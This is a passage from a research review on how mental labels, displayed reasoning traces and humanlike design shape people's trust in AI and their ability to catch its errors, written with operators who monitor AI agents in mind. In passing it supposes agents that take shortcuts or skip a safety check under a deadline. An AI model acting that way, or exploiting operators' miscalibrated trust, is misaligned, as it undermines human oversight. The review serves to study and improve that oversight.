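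The survey's 13 measures covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the two wordings using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. Here the two hypotheses were that wording has no effect and that it has some effect. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as likely under that hypothesis, while a factor near 1 means they were about equally likely under both.

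When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including views on safety testing and loss of control. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence is weaker for the packets about language models alone, which are closer to the systems that operators supervise. For those packets, it favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one, and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control.

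These results would mean little if no text could change people's minds in one sitting, so Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants openly alarming articles about AI risk. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37).

The result about society is more reliable than the one about safety testing because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The safety testing questions changed from asking, among other things, whether testing can eliminate flaws to asking whether it can prevent false statements, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the new wording. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between humanlike and plain packets, since both groups answered identical questions each time.

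Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. To test one way style could spread, they also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. People who had read the packets written in humanlike language did not clearly use more of it themselves than those who had read the plain ones.

### How plain the plain versions were

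An experiment can miss an effect of humanlike language if its plain version still contains some. Inie and colleagues removed only one kind of humanlike phrase from each pitch. For example, a finance app that "identifies" ways to save money in one version provides suggestions in the other, which still presents it as acting. Participants therefore chose between more and less humanlike pitches.

A similar problem affects the packets about language models. Both groups took the same quiz, which included "Introduced an in-depth reasoning process for complex problems" as a possible answer to a question about the main advance of an OpenAI model. People who had just read the plainly worded packet therefore saw a mental term before they gave their final opinions. One phrase probably did not cancel the packet's effect, but it made the two conditions more alike.

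Plain wording that is meant to change only the style of a description can also change what readers believe about the technology. The plain pitch for an email assistant replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose that assistant wrote of trusting it "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was AI. Another preferred JurisDecide because it did not use neural networks, although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks".

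Neutral labels for internal signals are hard to write. The label "active when a task keeps failing" still presents the model as something that tries and fails. Operators may take a more technical label for a more exact measurement than "desperate", though both would refer to the same pattern. Researchers who compare such labels should therefore ask operators what they think each one means, as well as how much they trust it.

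### Labels that also promise care or competence

Some experiments change a label and its meaning together. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested two words that companies and lawmakers use for AI. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can properly trust a machine, and some recommend "reliable" because it refers only to performance. The 478 participants read an expert definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three scenarios that used the same word for systems that help drivers plan, park and steer.

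The label made no significant difference to how accountable or blameworthy participants considered the AI. It also did not affect their confidence in driving with it or learning to drive with it. Participants then rated eight general statements, and most ratings were also similar across labels, including those for competence, general trust and intention to use the technology.

The "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly with two of the eight statements. One was that the technology cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003), and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.6 times as great in this group. The other was that learning to use such a system would be easy (p = 0.048), but this is weak evidence with eight statements tested.

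Dorsch and Deroy point out that their definition may explain the second result. Participants who agreed that the technology cares had just read in that definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the word "trustworthy" from the effect of its definition. Still, the results show that people can credit a machine with a kind attitude without trusting it more or being more inclined to use it. A study of mental labels that measured only trust could miss such a change in belief.

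In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 computing students took part in a practice job interview. Several days later, they saw scores from 0 to 100 for how concise and how anxious their answers had been. They believed that an AI model had produced the scores, but researchers had calculated them by hand using the same method for everyone.

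Half the students read that the model was "basic", a decision tree that a graduate student had trained on 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it was "advanced", a deep neural network that Meta had developed and trained on 63 million news articles. The students had to pass a quiz on this description before they could continue. They had already scored some of their own answers, so the researchers could see whether the students moved their scores closer to the system's after seeing its scores.

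The "advanced" group shifted further towards the system. In a randomly chosen pair with one student from each group, the student who had read "advanced" would have shifted more about 76% of the time. These students also gave scores closer to the system's overall and were more willing to apply its advice. The results for shifting and closeness remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. Reported trust did not differ significantly, but a sample of 42 people is too small to show that it was unaffected.

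Because the scores came from the same process in both groups, at most one group can have relied on them to the right degree. The description therefore led at least some students to rely on the scores too much or too little. Chu and colleagues did not include deliberately wrong scores, so their experiment cannot show whether the "advanced" group was too trusting or the "basic" group too dismissive. The experiment also did not vary the use of mental terms. The two descriptions differed in their accounts of the model's origin, training and complexity, which would give even a careful reader a reason to respond differently.

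### Telling people that a system feels or acts for itself

The largest effects come from an experiment that made claims about a system's mind. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an invented office assistant, Corion, to 2,702 people in the United States. They varied whether the description presented Corion as autonomous (self-governing) and whether it presented Corion as sentient (able to sense and feel).

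Each description had seven statements and an example. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and stops its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion feels "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze enters the room. In the opposite versions, Corion cannot turn itself on or cannot feel anything. All participants then read about a day when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

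The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion could be described as having either property, both or neither. Participants rated how much of a mind Corion has. They also gave their opinions on AI in general, including how people should treat it, whether fairness applies to it, whether it may cause harm, and whether governments should ban some advanced forms of it.

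Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The table gives d for three of the experiments. The values for the fourth are approximate conversions from the published F statistic, using d ≈ 2√(F/1447). Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant, and all the significant effects are increases.

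| Rating | Autonomy, experiment 1 | Sentience, experiment 2 | Autonomy, experiment 4 | Sentience, experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AI may cause harm | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | n.s. |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.30 | n.s. | n.s. |

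A d of 2.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the sentient description would rate Corion's mind higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other description about 93% of the time. With a d of 0.25, which is typical for moral consideration, the figure is 57%. If the description had no effect, it would be 50%.

Describing AI as sentient had no consistent effect on support for bans. It raised support in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third (d ≈ −0.15) and left it unchanged in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the release of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments may have changed how people thought about AI. Alternatively, sentience may have seemed less alarming once the text treated autonomy separately. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it but never significantly affected support for bans.

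The very large effects on mind ratings partly reflect whether participants understood and accepted the description. Someone who has just read that Corion experiences a wide range of emotions will naturally give a high answer when asked whether it has feelings. The effects on opinions that participants could not take directly from the text are more informative, and these were small to moderate.

Participants also inferred more than they had read. In the second experiment, the text described only Corion's feelings, yet it greatly increased ratings of Corion's autonomy (d = 1.64). Readers apparently assumed that something that feels can also act for itself. In the third and fourth experiments, the text stated separately whether Corion was autonomous, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell to about 0.4 to 0.45. People evidently fill gaps in a description with their own assumptions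 but mostly accept explicit statements.

LaCroix and colleagues argued that technical definitions do not stop readers from taking a mental term in its everyday sense. However, the Corion experiments suggest that a clear statement of what a description does not imply can prevent much of the overinterpretation. That statement was as long and prominent as the description itself, so a footnote in an audit report might not work as well.

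### Why style and claim give different results

The experiments that found small or no effects mostly changed the style of the description. Saying that an app "understands" tastes, rather than models them, gives people no new reason to expect different recommendations, whereas saying that Corion turns itself on and changes its own goals should lead them to expect quite different behaviour. The two kinds of change would therefore probably have different effects.

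Other differences between the experiments probably contributed. Pauketat and colleagues compared a claim with its denial, such as saying that a system has emotions or that it has none. Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues compared a humanlike phrase with a plainer one that did not deny the humanlike trait. People had also never heard of Corion, whereas many of those who read about language models had used one and already had opinions. No one has varied style and claim separately within the same text, so the distinction is a plausible but untested explanation of the pattern.

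The effect of the word "desperate" on an operator's screen could depend on how operators read it. If they treat it as a figure of speech, the studies of product pitches and news articles suggest it will have little immediate effect on their general opinions. If they take it literally, the Corion experiments suggest they will attribute more of a mind to the model and perhaps see it as slightly more dangerous or more deserving of consideration. Seeing it as dangerous could make an operator more willing to stop the system, while seeing it as deserving consideration could make them less willing.

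The setting may influence how people interpret a mental term. Customers expect exaggeration in a sales pitch and can easily discount "intelligent". On a monitoring screen, "desperate" appears beside a number that changes as the model works, so it looks like the name of a measured quantity. The label may therefore affect operators more than the same word would in an article, though no experiment has compared the two settings.

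One practical test of a change in wording is whether it would change how a reader who believes the description expects the system to behave. Replacing "thinks about the problem" with "processes the problem" may not. Replacing "desperate" with "active when a task keeps failing" probably would, because "desperate" also suggests that the system is more likely to take shortcuts. That replacement would therefore change the claim as well as the style, unless the neutral label added "shortcuts more likely".

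### From readers to operators

The participants in all five experiments differed from trained auditors. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. The students in the interview experiment knew about computing, but they were judging feedback on their own performance. Expertise might protect operators from a misleading word, but it might also make them more responsive to one, because they know enough to draw further conclusions from it.

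Participants also read each description in one or two sittings, while an operator may see the same label hundreds of times. Hou and colleagues suggest that an effect too small to notice after one reading could build up with repeated exposure. The effect could also fade, because an operator who has watched "desperate" rise many times without any trouble may come to treat it as an arbitrary name, much as few people think of the animal when they use a computer mouse. That would remove a misleading association, but it might also make the operator slower to respond when the signal mattered.

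The main limitation is that none of the participants supervised a system they could stop. Most gave opinions about AI or about products that did not exist. Only the interview experiment measured whether people followed a system's judgements, and it did not separate good judgements from bad ones. These studies therefore can't estimate sensitivity or criterion, or show whether a mental label would help an operator catch misconduct or merely prompt more interventions. Humanlike voices and personas raise further questions because they change the system itself.

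A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned either a mental or a neutral name to the same internal signal and measured what operators did. One may exist elsewhere, but the studies described here did not test this.

Such an experiment would need either many people or many decisions from each person. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

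n ≈ 16 / d²

An experiment would need about 200 people per group to detect an effect the size of sentience's effect on views about good treatment in the fourth Corion experiment (d = 0.28). It would need about 1,300 per group to detect one the size of autonomy's effect on perceived harm (d = 0.11). Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but would struggle to find that many experienced auditors.

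Researchers could instead have each auditor review many transcripts. Each auditor would see one signal with a mental label and a different signal with a neutral one, because seeing the same signal under both names would reveal the experiment's purpose. Other auditors would see the labels swapped. The researchers could then compare decisions about the same signal under both names, which would separate the effect of the label from the usefulness of the signal. Some transcripts would have to contain real misconduct, because harmless ones could reveal needless interventions but not missed misconduct.

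## Experiments that show users a model's reasoning or explanations

An operator who reads a reasoning trace may believe it shows how the system reached its result, and often has to decide immediately whether to accept that result. Researchers have recreated this situation with hiring decisions, exam problems and moral judgements. Several of these experiments include incorrect output, so they can test whether people get better at rejecting wrong output or just accept more output of every kind, which the experiments on wording could not test.

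### Hiring decisions with the reasoning on display

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each invented candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A statistical formula determined who should be hired, giving the most weight to personality fit (1.5), then experience (1.2) and education (1). Participants worked out the pattern from ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback along the way.

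For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model had the same two ratings, education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. One group saw a spinner with the text "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. The other groups watched either one or three paragraphs of reasoning appear word by word.

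| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participants know more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the one between 88.7% and 90.0% (p = 0.053). Three paragraphs had about the same effect on agreement as one.

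The higher agreement in the first row is reasonable, because the researchers had chosen the weights so that the model would be more accurate than people when both had the same information. Participants who followed it more often made slightly better decisions. With the third rating, people were more accurate than the model, so well-calibrated participants should have followed it much less. Every group did follow it less, but agreement fell by 11.5 points among those who saw no reasoning and by only about 9 among those who did. In Lee and See's terms, visible reasoning lowered the resolution of people's reliance, because their reliance changed less when the model's accuracy relative to their own changed.

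The extra rating improved everyone's accuracy, but it helped the people who saw extensive reasoning 3.2 percentage points less than those who saw none, a difference of less than one decision in 20. Some of the gap may come from differences in first-phase accuracy, since a group that is already more accurate has less room to improve in the second phase.

The original reasoning was too long to read, so Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite it into a longer and a shorter version. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the longer version and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the shorter one. Participants therefore read a case for the recommendation with most of the doubts removed. An unedited trace, with its hesitations and changes of direction, might have persuaded them less, but commercial products often show a tidied summary too.

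### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured separately how often people accepted a model's right answers and its wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight problems that most could follow but not solve, taken from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had answered half the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for accuracy.

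Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the published acceptance rates, with rejecting an answer counted as intervening. A higher c means people needed more evidence before rejecting an answer.

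| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures support only the first half of their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw a trace were more reluctant to reject answers, but they accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The argument in favour increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Only the two-sided version helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones without changing their overall willingness to accept answers, which makes it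 the most promising format for oversight.

The experiment was small, with about 100 judgements per acceptance rate. Chance could easily explain both the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments and the difference in d' between seeing a trace and seeing nothing.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated traces helpful in 56.5% of cases and arguments in favour of the answer in 83%, although a different model wrote those arguments afterwards and they contained no record of how the first model reached its answer. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning led people to accept too many answers. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

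### Finding the flaw in an explanation

An auditor often has to say where reasoning goes wrong, which is a different task from guessing whether its conclusion is right. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one picture and a short text about a moral situation, along with a model's step-by-step explanation and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

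When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people noticed the contradictions and 66% the inventions, but only 39% noticed that a step was missing. Of the people who read sound explanations, 15.5% also reported an error. If that is the false-alarm rate, d' is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unaltered explanations from six models.

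People who missed an error in the explanation agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who saw a sound explanation. Those who spotted an error gave much lower ratings, with trust at 1.99 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.12. Noticing an error may have reduced trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have had more reason to search for mistakes.

The researchers also varied how certain the explanations sounded, using words such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference.

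It is less clear that confident wording made readers worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The three percentages for tone average about 46%, but people reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations, so the tone figures evidently include sound explanations as well. Confident wording may only have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not the errors were real, which would be a change in criterion. Park and colleagues found the largest effect for missing steps, which suggests that readers overlooked some real flaws. Either possibility matters for labels on internal signals, because "the model is desperate" sounds certain even when the evidence is tentative.

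In the same paper, the researchers also asked models to find the same errors. With a general question, the models caught 31% of missing steps. With a list of the kinds of error to look for, they caught 79%, and false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20%. A question only about missing steps raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. The list made the models better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, while the narrower question mostly made them more likely to object. A similar list might help human operators, but nobody has tested this yet.

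The layout of the reasoning may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people recruited from university classes the same GPT-5 solutions in six formats. The final answers had all been correct, and the researchers then planted a single error in some of the traces. These are the results for four of the formats:

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Found the planted error |
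|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for critical evaluation, but it was among the worst for finding errors and produced the most false alarms. An organisation that chose its monitoring display by operators' preference could therefore choose badly. The exact ranking is uncertain because each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to a few people's answers. The formats differed in length and wording as well as structure.

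A reader who finds every mistake in a reasoning trace may still misunderstand how the trace influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate the next step. If the meaning of that step changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. They then gave 80 university graduates 50 questions, each with four sentences to choose from, exactly one of which had affected the step.

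Participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Those with AI experience did no better. When at least half chose the same sentence, it was correct only about 40% of the time.

An example shows why the task is so hard. A model working out how far someone runs writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed this step, though a reader would probably dismiss that sentence as filler. Deleting the more obvious source, an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the number in the question.

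The test used easy school mathematics, and changing a step need not change the answer. Still, Levy and colleagues' results suggest that the common practice of using traces to infer why an agent acted could be little better than guessing, even when every sentence in the trace is easy to understand. For example, an operator who reads that an agent considered a deadline and then skipped a safety check will naturally infer that the deadline caused the omission.

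### Accurate detail that wins undeserved support

The explanations in the experiments by Park and by Lim were flawed, but an explanation can also mislead people when every statement in it is true. Critics of data visualisation use the term "trust junk" for material that makes a system look trustworthy without helping anyone to judge it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether such material increases people's support for a highly discriminatory model.

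The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It ignored grades and predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data had passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three participants each reviewed eight candidates and predicted their results. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university computer scientists who had built the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with others' and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct, but none of it showed that only race and gender affected the prediction.

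People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When their predictions were wrong, they matched the model's 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Their trust scores were about 50% higher than the first group's. Ratings of racial fairness were 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in both of the others, but ratings of gender bias and general ethics did not differ significantly. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody in any group worked out what the model was using.

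Correll and colleagues' results suggest that monitors that display features, such as Tatsat and Shater's, need more than accurate names. Ten correctly named features listed beside an agent's action might reassure an auditor even if none of them had influenced the action.

Turning technical output into ordinary sentences can also raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model's predictions, with and without a language model's written explanation. The written explanation raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust in the prediction by 0.26. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most.

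Truss and colleagues did not test participants' understanding or their ability to recognise a bad prediction. They also instructed the language model to mention relevant accuracy improvements where it could. For a circuit-board inspection system, for example, the model wrote that charts like this one had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the added trust may therefore have come from favourable claims about the technology rather than a better understanding of the chart. People who use tools that turn activations into sentences could likewise feel better informed even when the sentences are confabulated.

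### The word "thinking" and the text beneath it

A thinking display combines a mental term, a block of text and a pause, and any of these could influence the reader. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied such displays in a chatbot that gave advice on personal problems. Their 234 participants each described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a pane with the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before each reply. The text stressed empathy and support for one group, and expertise and reliable evidence for the other. A third group saw no thinking. The advice came from the same prompt in all three groups.

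The researchers had GPT-4o write the "thinking" as a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions, such as an aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment". This text was not a reasoning trace and could not show how the chatbot had arrived at its advice, but it still changed how people saw the chatbot.

| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
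| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Supportive thinking made the chatbot seem significantly more emotionally responsive than expert thinking or no thinking did, and warmer than no thinking did. Expert thinking significantly raised understanding and trust compared with no thinking. Ratings of competence and people's wish to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly. In their comments, several people in the supportive group described the chatbot as "real" or "human", while those who saw expert thinking more often compared it to a textbook or a search engine. Some people in both groups were disappointed because the displayed thinking had led them to expect better advice than they got.

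The comparison between supportive and expert thinking is the clearest in the study. Both groups had the pane and the five-second wait, so the difference in emotional responsiveness must come from the text. The third group had no pane, thinking text or wait, so its lower ratings cannot be attributed to the absence of the word "thinking". Cox and colleagues collected only ratings and comments. They did not record whether anyone followed the advice, and they included no deliberately bad advice for people to reject.

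Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the word "thinking" from the effect of the reasoning text. The control group saw no reasoning, but they did see the words "AI is thinking" and waited as long as the people who saw brief reasoning. Telling people that the AI was thinking therefore cannot explain the higher agreement in the reasoning groups. The word may still have increased agreement in the control group too, and the comparison would not detect this. Palod and colleagues compared long traces with bare answers, so their result concerns the effect of the whole trace, not of what it is called.

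A cue that a system is busy does not always make it seem more human. In *Wait for It* (2026), people in virtual reality talked to an AI character that filled its pauses with different signals. They rated its humanlikeness 3.00 on a five-point scale when it showed a loading spinner and 3.83 when it gestured. One participant complained that the spinner "took away authenticity from the environment". The experiment did not vary the word "thinking", but it suggests that the effect of a thinking display may depend on whether it looks like a person pausing or a computer loading.

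None of these designs isolates the effect of the word "thinking". To do that, researchers would have to show two groups the same text, labelled "thinking" for one group and "intermediate text" for the other. The second label fits Kambhampati and colleagues' argument against treating traces as thoughts. Two more groups would see no text, only a spinner labelled "thinking" or "processing". With a known share of wrong answers, the researchers could compute d' and c for each group. The label might matter most when there is no text to read, since users who see the reasoning can also use it to judge the answer.

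### Showing that the answers vary

Some designers hope that showing users how a language model works will correct the impression that it is a thinking expert. Because a model picks each word partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) expected that people who saw this variation would be less likely to treat the model as human and would trust it more appropriately.

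Each of 19 participants received one question and saw GPT-4's answers in three ways: a single answer, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in colour. The questions included a logic puzzle, two factual questions and a request for advice on work and life. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, humanlikeness and mental effort.

The display had no significant effect on any of them. With so few participants, the study could have missed all but fairly large effects, and most of these participants had little tendency to see machines as human, which left little room to reduce it. The interviews suggest another reason, that people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. One person who saw conflicting answers decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another thought the variety showed how much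 the model knew. A third found variation more humanlike, because a person asked the same thing ten times will also word the answer differently each time.

Participants also checked the ten answers against one another. One would not even search the web if the main answer stayed the same. Swoopes and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of consistency, and their own logic puzzle illustrates the risk. The task is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Keira also has a brother but is the oldest in hers, yet eight of the ten answers the researchers published begin by naming her.

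## Experiments with humanlike machines, including switching them off

Experiments with humanlike machines test the effects of humanlike design, so they are only indirect evidence about labels such as "desperate". They are still useful because some let people switch the machine off, which the experiments on wording and visible reasoning did not.

### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could steer itself and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features and suggested when to use them. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and replaced the experimenter's explanations with recordings of a human voice.

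Participants rated the car after a drive of about six minutes. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them, who managed to avoid it. The researchers reasoned that people who trust a car stay calmer in an accident, so they measured the change in heart rate and had students judge from video how startled each driver looked.

The first row of the table uses a scale from 0 to 10. The other rows use standardised scores, where 0 is about the average for all participants.

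| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Waytz and colleagues conclude from both self-reports and bodily reactions that people trusted the car more as it became more humanlike. But the difference in self-reported trust between the two self-driving cars was not significant (p = 0.14). The evidence that the name and voice mattered comes mainly from the crash, where the Iris group was clearly calmer (d = 0.68).

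Calmness is an odd measure of trust, because a familiar voice might soothe people without changing their opinion of the car's driving. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28). Nobody could have prevented the crash by distrusting the car, so a calm driver was not making a mistake. The researchers did not measure whether drivers took back control when they should have, which is the behaviour that matters most for oversight.

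People also blamed Iris less than the unnamed car (d = 0.44). This was reasonable, because the other driver had clearly caused the crash. If operators were equally lenient when a humanlike system was at fault, they might investigate its errors less thoroughly, but the experiment did not include a crash that was Iris's fault.

### Trust in an adviser that is getting worse

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust broke down less easily when the adviser was more humanlike, especially under greater uncertainty. These differences largely disappeared when the researchers added humanlike behaviour meant to repair trust.

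The researchers call this resistance "trust resilience". It is useful when a good system makes an occasional mistake and the operator would otherwise abandon it. But the advice in these experiments was getting worse, so well-calibrated trust should have fallen with it. In Lee and See's terms, resilient trust of this kind has low resolution.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, casts doubt on the effect. Sixty people were asked the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The share of correct recommendations fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

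### A financial adviser called David

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) separated three humanlike features that designers often combine. Their 1,256 participants asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, and either the name David or a bot number. Its conversational style, including details such as the "thinking" dots, was either friendly or machinelike.

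Friendly conversation raised ratings of the chatbot's humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised them by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name had no effect. Together, the eight possible designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in these ratings. The designs had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's competence (p = 0.60) or on emotional trust (p = 0.28).

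People who considered the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues treat perceived humanlikeness as a cause of trust, but they randomly assigned only the chatbot's design and measured how humanlike people found it. People who already liked the chatbot may have rated it as more human, or some people may have given high ratings on every scale. The randomised comparison of designs provides no good evidence that a face or a name increases trust.

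The study used only questionnaires, and nobody had to invest any money, but it asked participants how risky it would be to follow the chatbot's recommendation. People who found the chatbot more humanlike considered its advice slightly riskier on average (a correlation of 0.10), although those who trusted its competence more considered the advice less risky. The same feature may therefore affect trust in an adviser and willingness to act on its advice differently.

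Studies in this area often find small or inconsistent effects. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, found mixed results in experiments on humanlike features, and several features had no effect or had an effect only under certain conditions. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* that such features did not increase trust.

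People can also overtrust a machine even when its humanlike features contribute little. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated life-or-death decisions and often changed their minds when an AI agent disagreed. The agents had introduced themselves as fallible, and their advice was random. Humanlike social behaviour increased trust modestly, while a humanlike body made little difference. Even completely neutral wording might therefore leave most of the overtrust in place.

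### A voice that signals its own mistakes

In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested whether humanlike features help people recognise bad advice. They cite an earlier analysis of 25 studies in which a humanlike face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust, whether researchers measured trust by self-report or by behaviour. They suspected that humanlike features help only when they give information about likely errors.

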